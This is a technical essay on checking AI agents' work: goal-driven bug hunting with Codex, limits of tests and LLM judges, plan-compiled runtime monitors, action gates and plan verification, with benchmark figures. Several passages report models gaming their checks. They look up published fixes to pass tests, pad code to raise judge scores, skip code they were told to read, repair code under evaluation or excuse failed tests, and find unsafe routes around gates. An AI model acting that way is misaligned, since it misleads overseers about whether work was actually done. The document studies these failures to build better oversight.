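One engineer built the automated system that found every bug the company submitted to the Rust programming language project. One was a miscompilation, in which the compiler turns correct source code into a faulty program, and the Rust project has since patched it. Another run found two potentially serious flaws in Keycloak, a login system. In a third method, Codex turned each project's past vulnerabilities into search rules. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the patched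 one, so the engineers had tested it for false acceptance and false rejection on one example of each. The rules flagged 11 possible variants across several projects.

The simplest prompts worked badly. "Find bugs in [X]" was one of the worst, because Codex couldn't tell when it had finished and kept reporting bugs with no practical importance. Too much detail also failed. Codex found nothing when the engineers supplied the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, but it found many when they described the type of bug in one sentence. Trail of Bits reported nine of these, and the maintainers had already fixed three.

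A threat model made the biggest difference. This document identifies the attacker, what the attacker controls and which kinds of damage count, and the engineers referred to one in almost every goal. In one prompt, they asked for exactly one previously unreported bug that would let a remote attacker run code under the default configuration, and they required a working demonstration. They specified the result closely but said almost nothing about how to search for it.

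The engineers also gave each agent only one outcome to pursue. When they asked Codex only to find bugs in the compression library zlib, it kept returning to the same part of the code. When they added a coverage requirement, it pursued coverage and its bug hunting suffered. They eventually had Codex identify five promising areas, ran a separate session on each, and let one more session explore the rest of the code.

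The engineers also expected Codex to take shortcuts. Before it started work, they asked it to look for easy ways to satisfy each goal and rewrite the criteria to rule them out. Codex tended to skip code they had told it to read, so they built a tool that records which lines it has opened.

For Rust, every candidate Codex found had to pass two judges. One checked whether the bug posed a real security risk, and a different model checked the demonstration against Rust's threat model. A person then looked for duplicates and chose what the company would submit.

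This is good evidence that `/goal` can help with open-ended work, and the fixes that outside maintainers accepted are its strongest part. It doesn't show how reliable the method is, because Trail of Bits, which ran the project jointly with OpenAI, doesn't report how many candidates the judges rejected or how many of those were real bugs. It also contradicts the makers' advice less than it first appears to, since the engineers replaced "find bugs" with conditions that an agent could test, and specialists handled what those conditions left out.

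### Why no check is cheap, deep and hard to game

Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of compromise is unavoidable. They judge a check by whether it is scalable (cheap enough to run many times), faithful (covers much of what the user intended) and robust (stays accurate when a capable model is trying to pass it). In their view, most existing methods have only two of these properties:

| Check | Cheap to run often | Covers the intent | Hard to game |
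|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, only a thin layer | Relatively |
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

This is a generalization about current methods. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide a nontrivial question about the behavior of every possible program. A program can still settle a particular case, such as whether the July invoices are in a folder. The stronger argument is that when developers reward a model for passing a check, training favors any way of passing it, including ways that miss the intent. The check therefore becomes less informative as the model improves. Four sets of experiments test parts of this argument.

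In one, the researchers trained a model to fix software bugs and added a monitor that inspected the full record of each attempt. It penalized shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. After each stretch of training, another model reviewed recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the researchers added recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
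|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows what the tests alone would have measured. By that measure, the model trained without the monitor is better, even though more than 40 percent of its passes involved a shortcut. That high share also casts doubt on the description of unit tests as relatively hard to game. The improvement from training with the monitor may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor penalized shortcuts in training and counted them in the results, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean pass.

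For web pages, LLM judges used checklists averaging about 26 items and ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human graders did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. On individual comparisons between two pages, they agreed with the human verdict only 34 to 41 percent of the time. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more here because a runtime monitor has to judge one result. When judges given only code and screenshots provided the training reward, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge given recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, didn't reward length this way.

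The paper calls users the most faithful verifiers, and a third experiment used engineers' replies to a coding assistant as feedback. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6 percent were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Training on this feedback produced a score of 28.1 percent on one internal benchmark, compared with 14.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. However, a language model labeled the replies, so the users' judgments reached training through an LLM judge. Neutral replies are also hard to interpret, because the user may be satisfied or may not have noticed a fault yet.

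The last experiment is closest to an open-ended goal. Other models wrote whole programs from a description. An evaluator agent turned the description into a checklist, inspected the programs, and gave each a checklist pass rate and an overall score. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, and some repaired the code they were supposed to assess or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best program from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but still more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6 percent.

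Wang and colleagues prefer the overall score to the checklist because checklist items differ in importance. They report that the overall score consistently tracks program quality better, and it did for all four models in their final comparison. But the checklist did better with three of the five sets of instructions they tried. They measured quality with each program's original test suite, the kind of check that they say covers only a thin layer of intent. An evaluator that found a real fault outside those tests would therefore be scored as less accurate.

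The researchers conclude that developers must keep revising their checks as models improve. But revision alone won't add a distinction that the checks lack. A repair that removes the cause of a bug and a workaround that hides its symptoms can both pass the same tests, and the researchers leave open how to reward the repair.

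## Compiling a plan into monitor functions

A programmer can write three invoice checks by hand, but an agent that makes a new plan for every request, and sometimes revises it halfway through, needs a program that produces the monitors from the plan. That program resembles a compiler that takes a plan as input and outputs code that runs alongside the agent.

### The procedure

The work has six stages:

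1. Parse the plan into a graph. Each step lists the conditions it needs and the conditions it makes true, and a link joins the step that makes a condition true to every step that needs it.
2. Bind each name in the plan to something a program can read. "The July invoices" becomes the files in the starting snapshot whose names begin with 2026-07, and "Dana" becomes an email address.
3. Emit one function per condition, which returns satisfied, violated or unknown.
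4. Decide when each function runs.
5. Combine the verdicts.
6. Choose whether to continue, repeat a step or ask for a new plan.

Binding is easy to get wrong without noticing. If the address book has two Danas and one model does both the planning and the binding, it may pick the wrong Dana in both steps. `total_emailed` then passes even though the email went to the wrong person.

The emitted function can also be weaker than the condition, as with the GenPlanX check that accepts any table. Borrajo and colleagues formally define the action's effect as making the contents of one particular file available. The planner's guarantee that the plan reaches the goal depends on that effect, but nothing tests whether it occurred.

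This pseudocode covers all six stages. `required[step]` holds the conditions that must be true now for the plan to work from that step onward.

```python
def compile_plan(plan, goal):
    steps = parse(plan)                      # each step lists what it needs and makes
    steps.append(Step("done", needs=goal, makes=set()))
    monitors = {c: emit(c, bind(c)) for s in steps for c in s.needs}

    required, pending = {}, set()
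    for step in reversed(steps):             # work backward from the goal
        pending = step.needs | (pending - step.makes)
        required[step] = pending
    return steps, monitors, required

def run(plan, goal):
    for _ in range(1 + MAX_REPLANS):
        steps, monitors, required = compile_plan(plan, goal)
        runs = {step: 0 for step in steps}
        while True:
            verdicts = {c: check() for c, check in monitors.items()}
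            if "unknown" in verdicts.values():
                wait()                       # after a deadline, ask a person
                continue
            ready = [s for s in steps
                     if all(verdicts[c] == "satisfied" for c in required[s])]
            if not ready or runs[ready[-1]] == MAX_RUNS:
                break                        # no usable step, or too many tries
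            step = ready[-1]                 # the latest usable step
            if step.name == "done":
                return "success"
            execute(step)
            runs[step] += 1
        plan = replan(plan, verdicts)
    return "failure"
```

The last step, "done", does nothing. It is there so that the user's goal can be treated as one more set of needs. For the invoice job, the compiler produces this:

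| Step | Needs | Makes true | Required to start here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | July invoices exist | Archived | July invoices exist |
| Add up | Archived | Total recorded | Archived |
| Email | Total recorded | Total emailed | Total recorded, archived |
| Done | Archived, total emailed | – | Archived, total emailed |

Sending the email doesn't depend on the archive, but the goal does, so "archived" stays on the list for the email step.

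Now suppose that a file-syncing program moves one July invoice back to the old folder while the agent is sending the email.

| When the monitors run | Archived | Total recorded | Total emailed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Violated | Violated | Violated | Archive |
| After archiving | Satisfied | Violated | Violated | Add up |
| After adding up | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | Email |
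| After emailing | Violated | Violated | Satisfied | Archive |
| After archiving again | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Done |

In the fourth row, the check on the total also fails, because it compares the total with an archive that is now missing one invoice. The agent repeats only the archiving. If the system had tested each result only once, right after its step, it would have passed all three steps and left the invoice in the wrong folder. Restarting the plan from the top would have sent Dana a second email.

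The wait on "unknown" also guards against a second email, in case the mail server goes down just after the agent sends the first.

The compiler writes monitors only for conditions in the plan. No step in this plan requires the August invoices to stay where they are, so no monitor checks them.

### PLANEX and the latest usable step

The rule in `run`, to resume at the latest step from which the plan still works, dates back to *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971). The paper described it for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar and a television camera. A planning program called STRIPS worked out a sequence of actions, using a description of each action that listed its preconditions, the statements it adds to the robot's model of the world and the statements it deletes. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution.

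Before each action, PLANEX needed to know which statements mattered for the rest of the plan. For a plan with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and goal *G*, Fikes defined a series of sets that he called kernels:

- *K*ₙ₊₁ = *G*
- *K*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − add(*a*ᵢ))

Here pre(*a*ᵢ) is the set of statements that action *i* needs, and add(*a*ᵢ) is the set it makes true. The backward loop in `compile_plan` computes the same sets. PLANEX tested the kernels from the goal backward. If the goal kernel was true, it stopped. Otherwise it executed the action after the first true kernel it found, then tested again. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

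Fikes traces an anticipated run in which the robot must push three boxes together and its model of the rooms is wrong in three places. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box that isn't in the model. It backs up, takes a picture and adds the obstacle. The same kernel is still true, so PLANEX repeats the action. The robot then reaches the spot where the first box should be and finds nothing there. Another picture shows that the box is already beside the second one, so PLANEX skips the push. A closed door then blocks the robot's way to the third box, and no kernel is true, so PLANEX gives STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a detour through two other doors that ends just before the last step of the old plan, and the robot finishes from there.

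So PLANEX could repeat steps, skip steps and replan with one rule, and a new plan only had to reach some point on the old one. A year later, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) replaced the names of particular objects in the plan with variables. In its imagined example, a robot means to push a box under a window so that it can climb up, and discovers that another box is already there. Because the kernel contains variables, the robot can use the other box. Conditions for an office monitor can be generalized in the same way. "There is an email to Dana with the total" is a better condition than "the message created in step 3 is in the sent mail", because a colleague may already have sent her the total.

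In *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith later restated the method in formal logic and proved it correct. The method executes an action exactly when the plan still works from that action onward and does not work from any later starting point. They had a practical interest in this because their soccer-playing robots observed the field about ten times a second. Something always differed from the prediction, but a difference that leaves the relevant kernel true needs no response.

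The proof assumes that the action descriptions are correct. People wrote the descriptions for STRIPS, which covered a few actions in a small set of rooms. When a language model lists a step's preconditions and effects, they are guesses, and PLANEX's rule is only as reliable as those guesses.

### Monitoring the links between steps

Testing between steps can still miss a failure. Suppose another program overwrites `total.txt` while the agent is composing the email, and the agent copies the new, wrong figure. After the agent sends the email, its figure matches the file, so `total_emailed` passes. `total_recorded` fails, but no remaining step depends on it, so the loop returns "success".

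In *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure* (1994), Reece and Tate proposed monitors that would catch this. Their planner records which step makes each condition true and which later step needs it. The execution system turns each record into a monitor that covers the time between those two steps. In their transport example, if a vehicle has to be at a certain town for a later step, a monitor checks its location until that step. For the invoices, the link from "add up" to "email" would produce a monitor that runs whenever `total.txt` changes, until the agent has sent the message.

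Reece and Tate's scheme differs from testing every postcondition in what it tests and for how long. It doesn't monitor effects that no later step uses. If archiving is also supposed to add a line to a log that no later step reads, a missing line fails a postcondition test, but no monitor checks for it. When a later step does use an effect, the scheme keeps monitoring that effect instead of testing it once after the action. Reece and Tate give the case of an action whose effects a later action needs days afterward. If something undoes those effects in the meantime, a system that tests only preconditions and postconditions won't detect this until the later action is due. A monitor can detect it earlier, while there is still time for a repair.

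Each monitor begins inactive, becomes active when execution reaches the start of its interval, and expires when the interval ends. It ignores a false reading if a step that should make the condition true hasn't run yet. When an active monitor finds a real violation, the system can run another action to restore the condition, request a repair from the planner, or give up on the task if there is too little time for a repair. An action that restores the condition may break something that another step depends on.

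These monitors react to updates in the system's model of the world and do no sensing themselves, so they are only as current as the last reading. More frequent readings cost something. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats the timing of checks as a trade-off between that cost and the value of an early warning. For a perfectly accurate check made just before a step, the expected value is

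Pr(failure) × (value of the best repair if warned − value of the best repair after failing)

and the check is worth making if this exceeds its cost. His example is a driver who could ask about traffic on a later stretch of road. Asking hours ahead may be pointless, because the jam could clear and there may be a good detour nearer the time.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the total changes before the email goes out, and that a wrong figure would take up 30 minutes of Dana's time. A warning then saves 18 seconds on average. Rereading a small file takes far less than that, so the monitor should do it. Asking a person to spend two minutes checking the total would take more time than it saves. Boutilier's full model also allows for checks that give wrong answers and for conditions that fail and then recover, but it needs probabilities that an office rarely has.

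Monitors can be generated without a language model when formal action descriptions exist. In *RVPLAN*, Ferrando and Cardoso translate each action's preconditions into temporal logic and build a monitor from the formula. In their example, a rover inspects tanks of radioactive material and must not enter a cell with high radiation, but the levels can change after the planner has finished. The tool can build monitors from a finished plan, which specifies the actual cells and tanks, or from the action descriptions alone, in which case the monitors cover any plan. The monitors check each precondition when the action occurs, so they give less warning than Reece and Tate's, but they don't need a record of which steps depend on which.

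### VeriMAP

Most requests to a language-model agent don't include formal action descriptions. In VeriMAP (Xu et al., October 2025), the planning model writes the checks along with the plan.

The planner outputs a graph of subtasks in a structured data format. Each subtask has an instruction, named inputs, named outputs and a list of checks. Because the outputs are named, a Python check can refer to `outputs["total"]` without searching the executor's prose for a number. The Python checks therefore test what the executor returns, which in an office task may differ from what is in the folder.

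The planner's prompt calls for Python tests that cover the output's structure, its correctness and edge cases, with one assertion per code block. The LLM judge that handles the ordinary-language checks has the same tools as the executor and is instructed to verify every claim independently. A subtask passes only if all its checks pass.

A smaller model executes each subtask. It receives the instruction and the inputs, but not the user's overall request. If a subtask fails three times, the planner receives the old plan and a record of the failure and writes a new plan. VeriMAP allows five rounds and starts each new plan from the beginning. Restarting is harmless for the questions, programs and mathematics problems in the tests, but a job that sends email could send duplicates.

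The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) as the planner and GPT-4o mini (July 2024) as the executor and judge. Both models are far behind today's. The table gives accuracy in percent. The baselines are a single agent with tools, a planner whose executors have no checks, and a planner with one general-purpose judge that compares each output with its instruction.

| Benchmark | Single agent (GPT-4.1) | Planner, no checks | Planner, general judge | VeriMAP |
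|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP scored highest on all five, but some of the margins are small. Its lead over the single agent is three programs out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard and two problems out of 500 on Olympiads. The paper's introduction gives the Olympiads gain as 9.8 points, but in this table the Olympiads gain is 0.4 and the MultiHopRAG gain is 9.8.

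The planner that divided the work without checking it scored below the single GPT-4.1 agent on every benchmark, partly because a weaker model executed the plan. VeriMAP used the same weaker executor but recovered the lost accuracy, much of it through replanning. When Xu and colleagues allowed only one round, accuracy fell from 41.2 to 32.0 percent on Olympiads and from 40.5 to 31.1 percent on BigCodeBench-Hard.

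They also tried two other planners, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-4o mini still doing the subtasks. Here the single agent sometimes won:

| Model | Benchmark | Single agent | VeriMAP with that model as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HumanEval | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| o3 | Olympiads | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MultiHopRAG | 84.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | HumanEval | 95.7 | 87.6 |
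| Claude Sonnet 4 | Olympiads | 34.2 | 47.7 |

On MultiHopRAG, the general judge also beat VeriMAP's custom checks with both of these planners. If a strong model can already do a task in one go, splitting the task up and giving the parts to a weaker model may hurt performance more than the checks help.

### What VeriMAP's checks caught

Xu and colleagues also report how often the checks were wrong. They don't state the denominator, but the figures fit shares of all tasks, apart from one entry for the general judge on HumanEval, where the wrong answers it accepted outnumber all its wrong answers. On that reading, VeriMAP's results are as follows, in percent of all tasks:

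| Benchmark | Wrong answers | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.8 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 59.5 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| GSM8K | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Olympiads | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

On Olympiads, VeriMAP answered 58.8 percent of the problems incorrectly, and its checks passed about 94 percent of those wrong answers (55.4 percent of all problems). An answer that passed every check was therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though VeriMAP ran an average of 11 Python checks and five LLM-judge checks on each problem.

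The checks had the opposite problem on the programming benchmarks. They caught more than 60 percent of the wrong programs, but about four in five of the HumanEval programs they rejected were correct. Tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard averaged 14 Python checks each, and when every assertion must pass, one mistaken assertion fails the subtask.

These figures cover only the answers left after the retries, so they leave out errors that a check caught and the executor then fixed. The checks therefore caught a larger share of all errors than the table suggests. In one of the paper's examples, an Olympiad problem, the task is to find a number *x* that doesn't solve a certain equation for any value of a second quantity *a*. Rearranging the equation gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at 2 and −2, and the executors in both systems gave both numbers as answers. But at −2 the numerator is also zero,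 and the equation holds for every *a*. The general judge was given only the fraction and accepted the answer. VeriMAP's plan had passed the original equation to that step, where a Python check rejected −2, and the next attempt was right.

Even so, VeriMAP's checks were no better than the general judge at detecting wrong answers on Olympiads. The general judge accepted wrong answers on 65.4 percent of tasks, ten points more than VeriMAP. But its system also gave more wrong answers, on 71.0 percent of tasks, so the judge accepted about 92 percent of them, much the same share as VeriMAP. VeriMAP accepted wrong answers on fewer tasks because it finished with fewer wrong answers.

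### Three states of progress

VeriMAP's checks run when the executor hands over its output, and an output either passes or fails. A robot halfway through heating a mug has done neither. ProLoop, a planning system from October 2026, evaluates the subgoal after every action. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ProLoop*, have a language model turn each subgoal into a short list of desired conditions. A classifier then compares each condition with a record of the current state and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved. If the mug should be hot, a record that it has been cooled contradicts the condition, while no record of its temperature leaves it unresolved. The labels combine into one of three states:

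- deviated, if any condition is contradicted or the environment rejected the last action as invalid;
- completed, if every condition is supported and the action was valid;
- ongoing, in every other case.

ProLoop doesn't intervene or trigger a retry while a subgoal is ongoing. If the subgoal is marked as deviated, ProLoop adds the conflicting facts to the prompt and asks for a correction. When the subgoal is completed, the planner writes the next one. But "unresolved" covers both a condition that is not yet true and one that the robot can't observe. The warehouse door's sensor repeats the last command, so an accurate record would mark the door's state as unresolved, and the subgoal would stay ongoing until the run hit its step limit.

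Zou and colleagues tested ProLoop on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent explores through text. With the small model Qwen3-14B, ProLoop succeeded on 96.5 percent of the tasks, while the best of four other methods succeeded on 83.6 percent. ProLoop also took about ten actions per task, a third fewer than that method. With GPT-5.6, the gap in success rates was narrower, at 97.5 against 92.5 percent.

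Much of the gain comes from ending subgoals at the right time. When Qwen3-14B judged whether a subgoal was complete, 16.1 percent of subgoals ended too early and 68.7 percent ended on time. With the monitor, none ended early and 98.7 percent ended on time. Replacing the classifier with direct judgments by the language model cut overall success to 86.6 percent, even though the model had the same conditions and record.

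The classifier is a trained network, not code compiled from a plan. Another language model labeled its training examples, which came from ALFWorld's training environments, and people spot-checked the labels. ALFWorld also describes its state in sentences regular enough for a parser to read exactly. On a physical robot, which has to interpret camera images, ProLoop succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on two tasks.

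### Returning to a parent subgoal

A correction helps when the subgoal is right and the last action was wrong, but sometimes the subgoal itself is wrong. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's goals in a stack, with the user's request at the bottom and the active subgoal on top. A language model checks whether the active subgoal still contributes to the request and whether it is feasible now. It does this when the subgoal becomes active, after a failure, and after any important change in the environment.

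| Verdict | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Complete | Removes the subgoal and resumes its parent |
| Useful but blocked | Adds the missing prerequisite on top of it |
| No longer useful | Drops it and returns to the parent |

If the agent fails twice in a row on the same subgoal, the model also diagnoses the cause. Depending on the diagnosis, the system retries the subgoal, adds a new prerequisite or returns to the parent goal. After returning, it reassesses the parent too, so it can move up several levels. PLANEX also chose where in a plan to resume, but by testing conditions computed in advance. This system relies on the model's own judgments instead, and a wrong judgment puts the wrong goal on the stack.

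In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle the cost of a shared dinner through a payment app. Its first search failed because it wasn't logged in. The verifier judged the subgoal useful but blocked and added "log in" as a subgoal to complete first, and the run passed all ten tests. An agent using ReAct, the standard loop of reasoning and acting, kept sending unauthorized requests and passed one test.

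The size of the benefit depends on the model. These are success rates on AppWorld's harder set of 417 tasks:

| Model | ReAct | Verify-Backtrack Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The loop also doubled the number of tokens per task for Qwen3.5-9B. It beat ReAct by 6 to 14 points with all three models on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab.

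On AppWorld, the loop's more common remedy was to add a prerequisite, which it did in 34 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the model and task set. It returned to a parent in 4 to 27 percent. Both verification and diagnosis seem necessary. On AppWorld's easier set, GPT-4o succeeded on 48.8 percent of tasks with ReAct and 50.0 percent with the full loop, but on only 39.3 percent when Liu and colleagues removed the diagnosis.

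Going back to a parent changes the plan but not the environment. If the agent has already sent a payment request under the abandoned subgoal, the new plan has to start from a state where that request has been sent.

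## Checking the plan and each action before it runs

A monitor that runs after a step can have the agent archive an invoice again, but it can't take back a payment request. When a mistake is hard to undo, the check has to come before the action. The check can test a single proposed action just before the agent takes it, or examine the whole plan before the agent starts work.

### Three questions

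| Question | When the check runs | What it catches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agent reached this subgoal? | After a step | Missing or faulty work | It can't undo what the step did |
| May this action run now? | Before each tool call | A forbidden action, even one that isn't in the plan | It can't detect a required action that the agent never attempts |
| Can this plan ever break a rule? | Before the first tool call | A missing or misplaced step on any branch of the plan | The agent may not follow the plan |

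The monitor functions described so far mostly address the first question. A gate, a check that runs before an action and can block it, addresses the second. Static plan verification, which examines the plan without running it, addresses the third.

A gate for the invoice job can reuse two of the existing checks:

```python
# Gate: runs whenever the agent asks to send an email
def may_email_dana(call, now):
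    if call.to != "dana@example.com":
        return "allow"
    if total_emailed(now):
        return "block: Dana already has the total"
    if not total_recorded(now):
        return "block: total.txt does not match the archive"
    return "allow"
```

The gate uses `total_recorded`, which as a monitor tests the postcondition of adding up the invoices, to test a precondition of sending the email. The gate would also catch the overwritten `total.txt` that the checks between steps missed, because it runs when the agent asks to send the email.

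Gates check one call at a time, which leaves two kinds of error. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from a computer security team. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate an incident's ticket before finishing. No single tool call breaks that rule, so a gate has nothing to block unless the system also treats finishing as an action.

The other rule allows the agent to cut a computer off from the network only if the incident response team approves. A gate can enforce this rule, but if the plan includes a long analysis of an alert and no request for approval, the gate stops the agent only at the last step, after the analysis has used time and tokens. Checking the plan first reveals the missing step before the agent starts, when the planner can still add it.

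Blocking an action late in a plan does more damage when the earlier steps are irreversible. Suppose a plan cancels a passenger's flight and then tries to book another with a forbidden form of payment. The gate correctly blocks the booking, but the passenger is left without a flight because the first one has already been cancelled.

### Four small gates

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case in which gates that block actions made an agent more successful, although such gates might be expected to trade usefulness for safety. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark where the agent serves customers played by a second language model.

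The airline's tools are permissive. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, while the rules on who may cancel are in a document that the agent has to read and apply. In 78 percent of the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, it left the database in the wrong state without triggering an error message.

Reddy and colleagues added four short functions. They block a cancellation that breaks the fare rules, a baggage change that breaks the allowance, any change to the number of passengers, and any change to a record the agent hasn't read. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else. These are the success rates on the 50 tasks:

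| Agent and measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, five trials per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new trials per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all five trials | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, five trials per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain came mostly from the tasks where a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be chance. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because nobody has repeated it and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

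In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, agents with the gate solved the task 16 times out of 16, while agents without the gate solved it at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking data, so the customer's false information doesn't affect it.

The gates varied a lot in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with a reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were false rejections. In a test of five candidate gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any other gate raised it. But the drop was small, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain.

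Correctly blocking an action doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted route. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same gate and failed all five trials. On τ-bench, this benchmark's predecessor, Dantas and colleagues report that even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. That finding and the gain from the four gates each rest on a single study. Together they suggest that a gate's value depends heavily on what the agent does after it is blocked.

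Gates also add little when the tools already enforce the rules. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the tool rejects a forbidden cancellation and returns an error. Adding gates there reduced successes from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, partly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

If one of these gates crashes, the action goes ahead. This prevents programming errors from causing false rejections, but it also allows actions that the gate hasn't finished checking. When an action can't be undone, it is usually better to block it by default and ask a person.

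### Rules for gates, and errors in the rules

Python functions are awkward to review when there are hundreds of them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which every rule has three parts:

- a trigger, such as the agent being about to transfer money;
- a check, such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family;
- an enforcement, which is to stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider.

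AgentSpec's hand-written rules blocked more than 90 percent of unsafe programs from a coding agent and every hazardous task given to a robot agent. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Testing a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its rules for protecting sensitive files tended to cover only the files named in its examples. These rules are valid code, and the mistakes show up only when someone compares the rules with their intended purpose.

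In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such rules can't work at all. Their compiler has a language model turn each sentence of a written policy into draft gates, then compares the drafts with the list of available tools. It found structural defects in 29 of 79 drafts for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy. One policy sentence required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting gate blocked every tool until then, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Other drafts required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

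The compiler repairs or discards such rules without using a language model, but it tests rules one at a time, so two of them can still block each other.

A rule can run and still be wrong. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a gate that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the gate on old transcripts, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The replay needs no new test cases, and a designer could do the same with the logs of any agent already in use.

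With the repaired gates, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in retail. The airline agent also attempted 116 changes instead of 353, but its task success didn't fall. The gates accept facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy them by writing "the customer has approved this".

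### Verifying a plan before it runs

*Soteria* (November 2026), from researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, describes a system that checks the plan first and then each action, using two kinds of rules. A tool contract states one tool's precondition and postcondition. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive, and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number. A policy rule governs the sequence of calls. For example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it. A language model drafts the rules, and people correct and complete them.

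The planning model writes each plan as a guarded transition system. A *state* is a point in the procedure. A *transition* leads from one state to another and may call a tool on the way. A *guard* is a condition that must be true before the agent can take that transition. The paper's example is a plan for cancelling a reservation, under a simplified policy that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

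| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel, if the hours are 24 or fewer; otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | None | End, task completed |
| Not permitted | None | End, request refused |

The plan looks sensible, but it never checks whether the passenger has flown. To find the omission, the verifier first creates an empty log for each tool that the policy rule mentions, in this case the cancellation tool and the flown-status check. It then follows every path through the plan without calling any tools, treating each result as any value that the tool's contract allows. Whenever a path reaches one of the two tools, the verifier adds an entry with the step number, the reservation number and the result. At each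 end state it tries to prove that

∀ *c* ∈ Cancel, ∃ *f* ∈ NotFlown: *f*.step < *c*.step ∧ *f*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *f*.result = true

In words, every cancellation must follow a check confirming that no flight on the same reservation has been flown. On the path to "Not permitted", the cancellation log is empty, so the rule holds. On the path to "Done", the cancellation log has one entry and the check log has none, so the proof fails. The planner then receives an error that names the broken rule and has to repair the plan.

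The repaired plan needs both a call to the flown-status check and a guard that allows the cancellation only when the result is true. An ordinary test on a passenger who hadn't flown wouldn't reveal a missing guard, but the verifier would reveal it because it considers both results.

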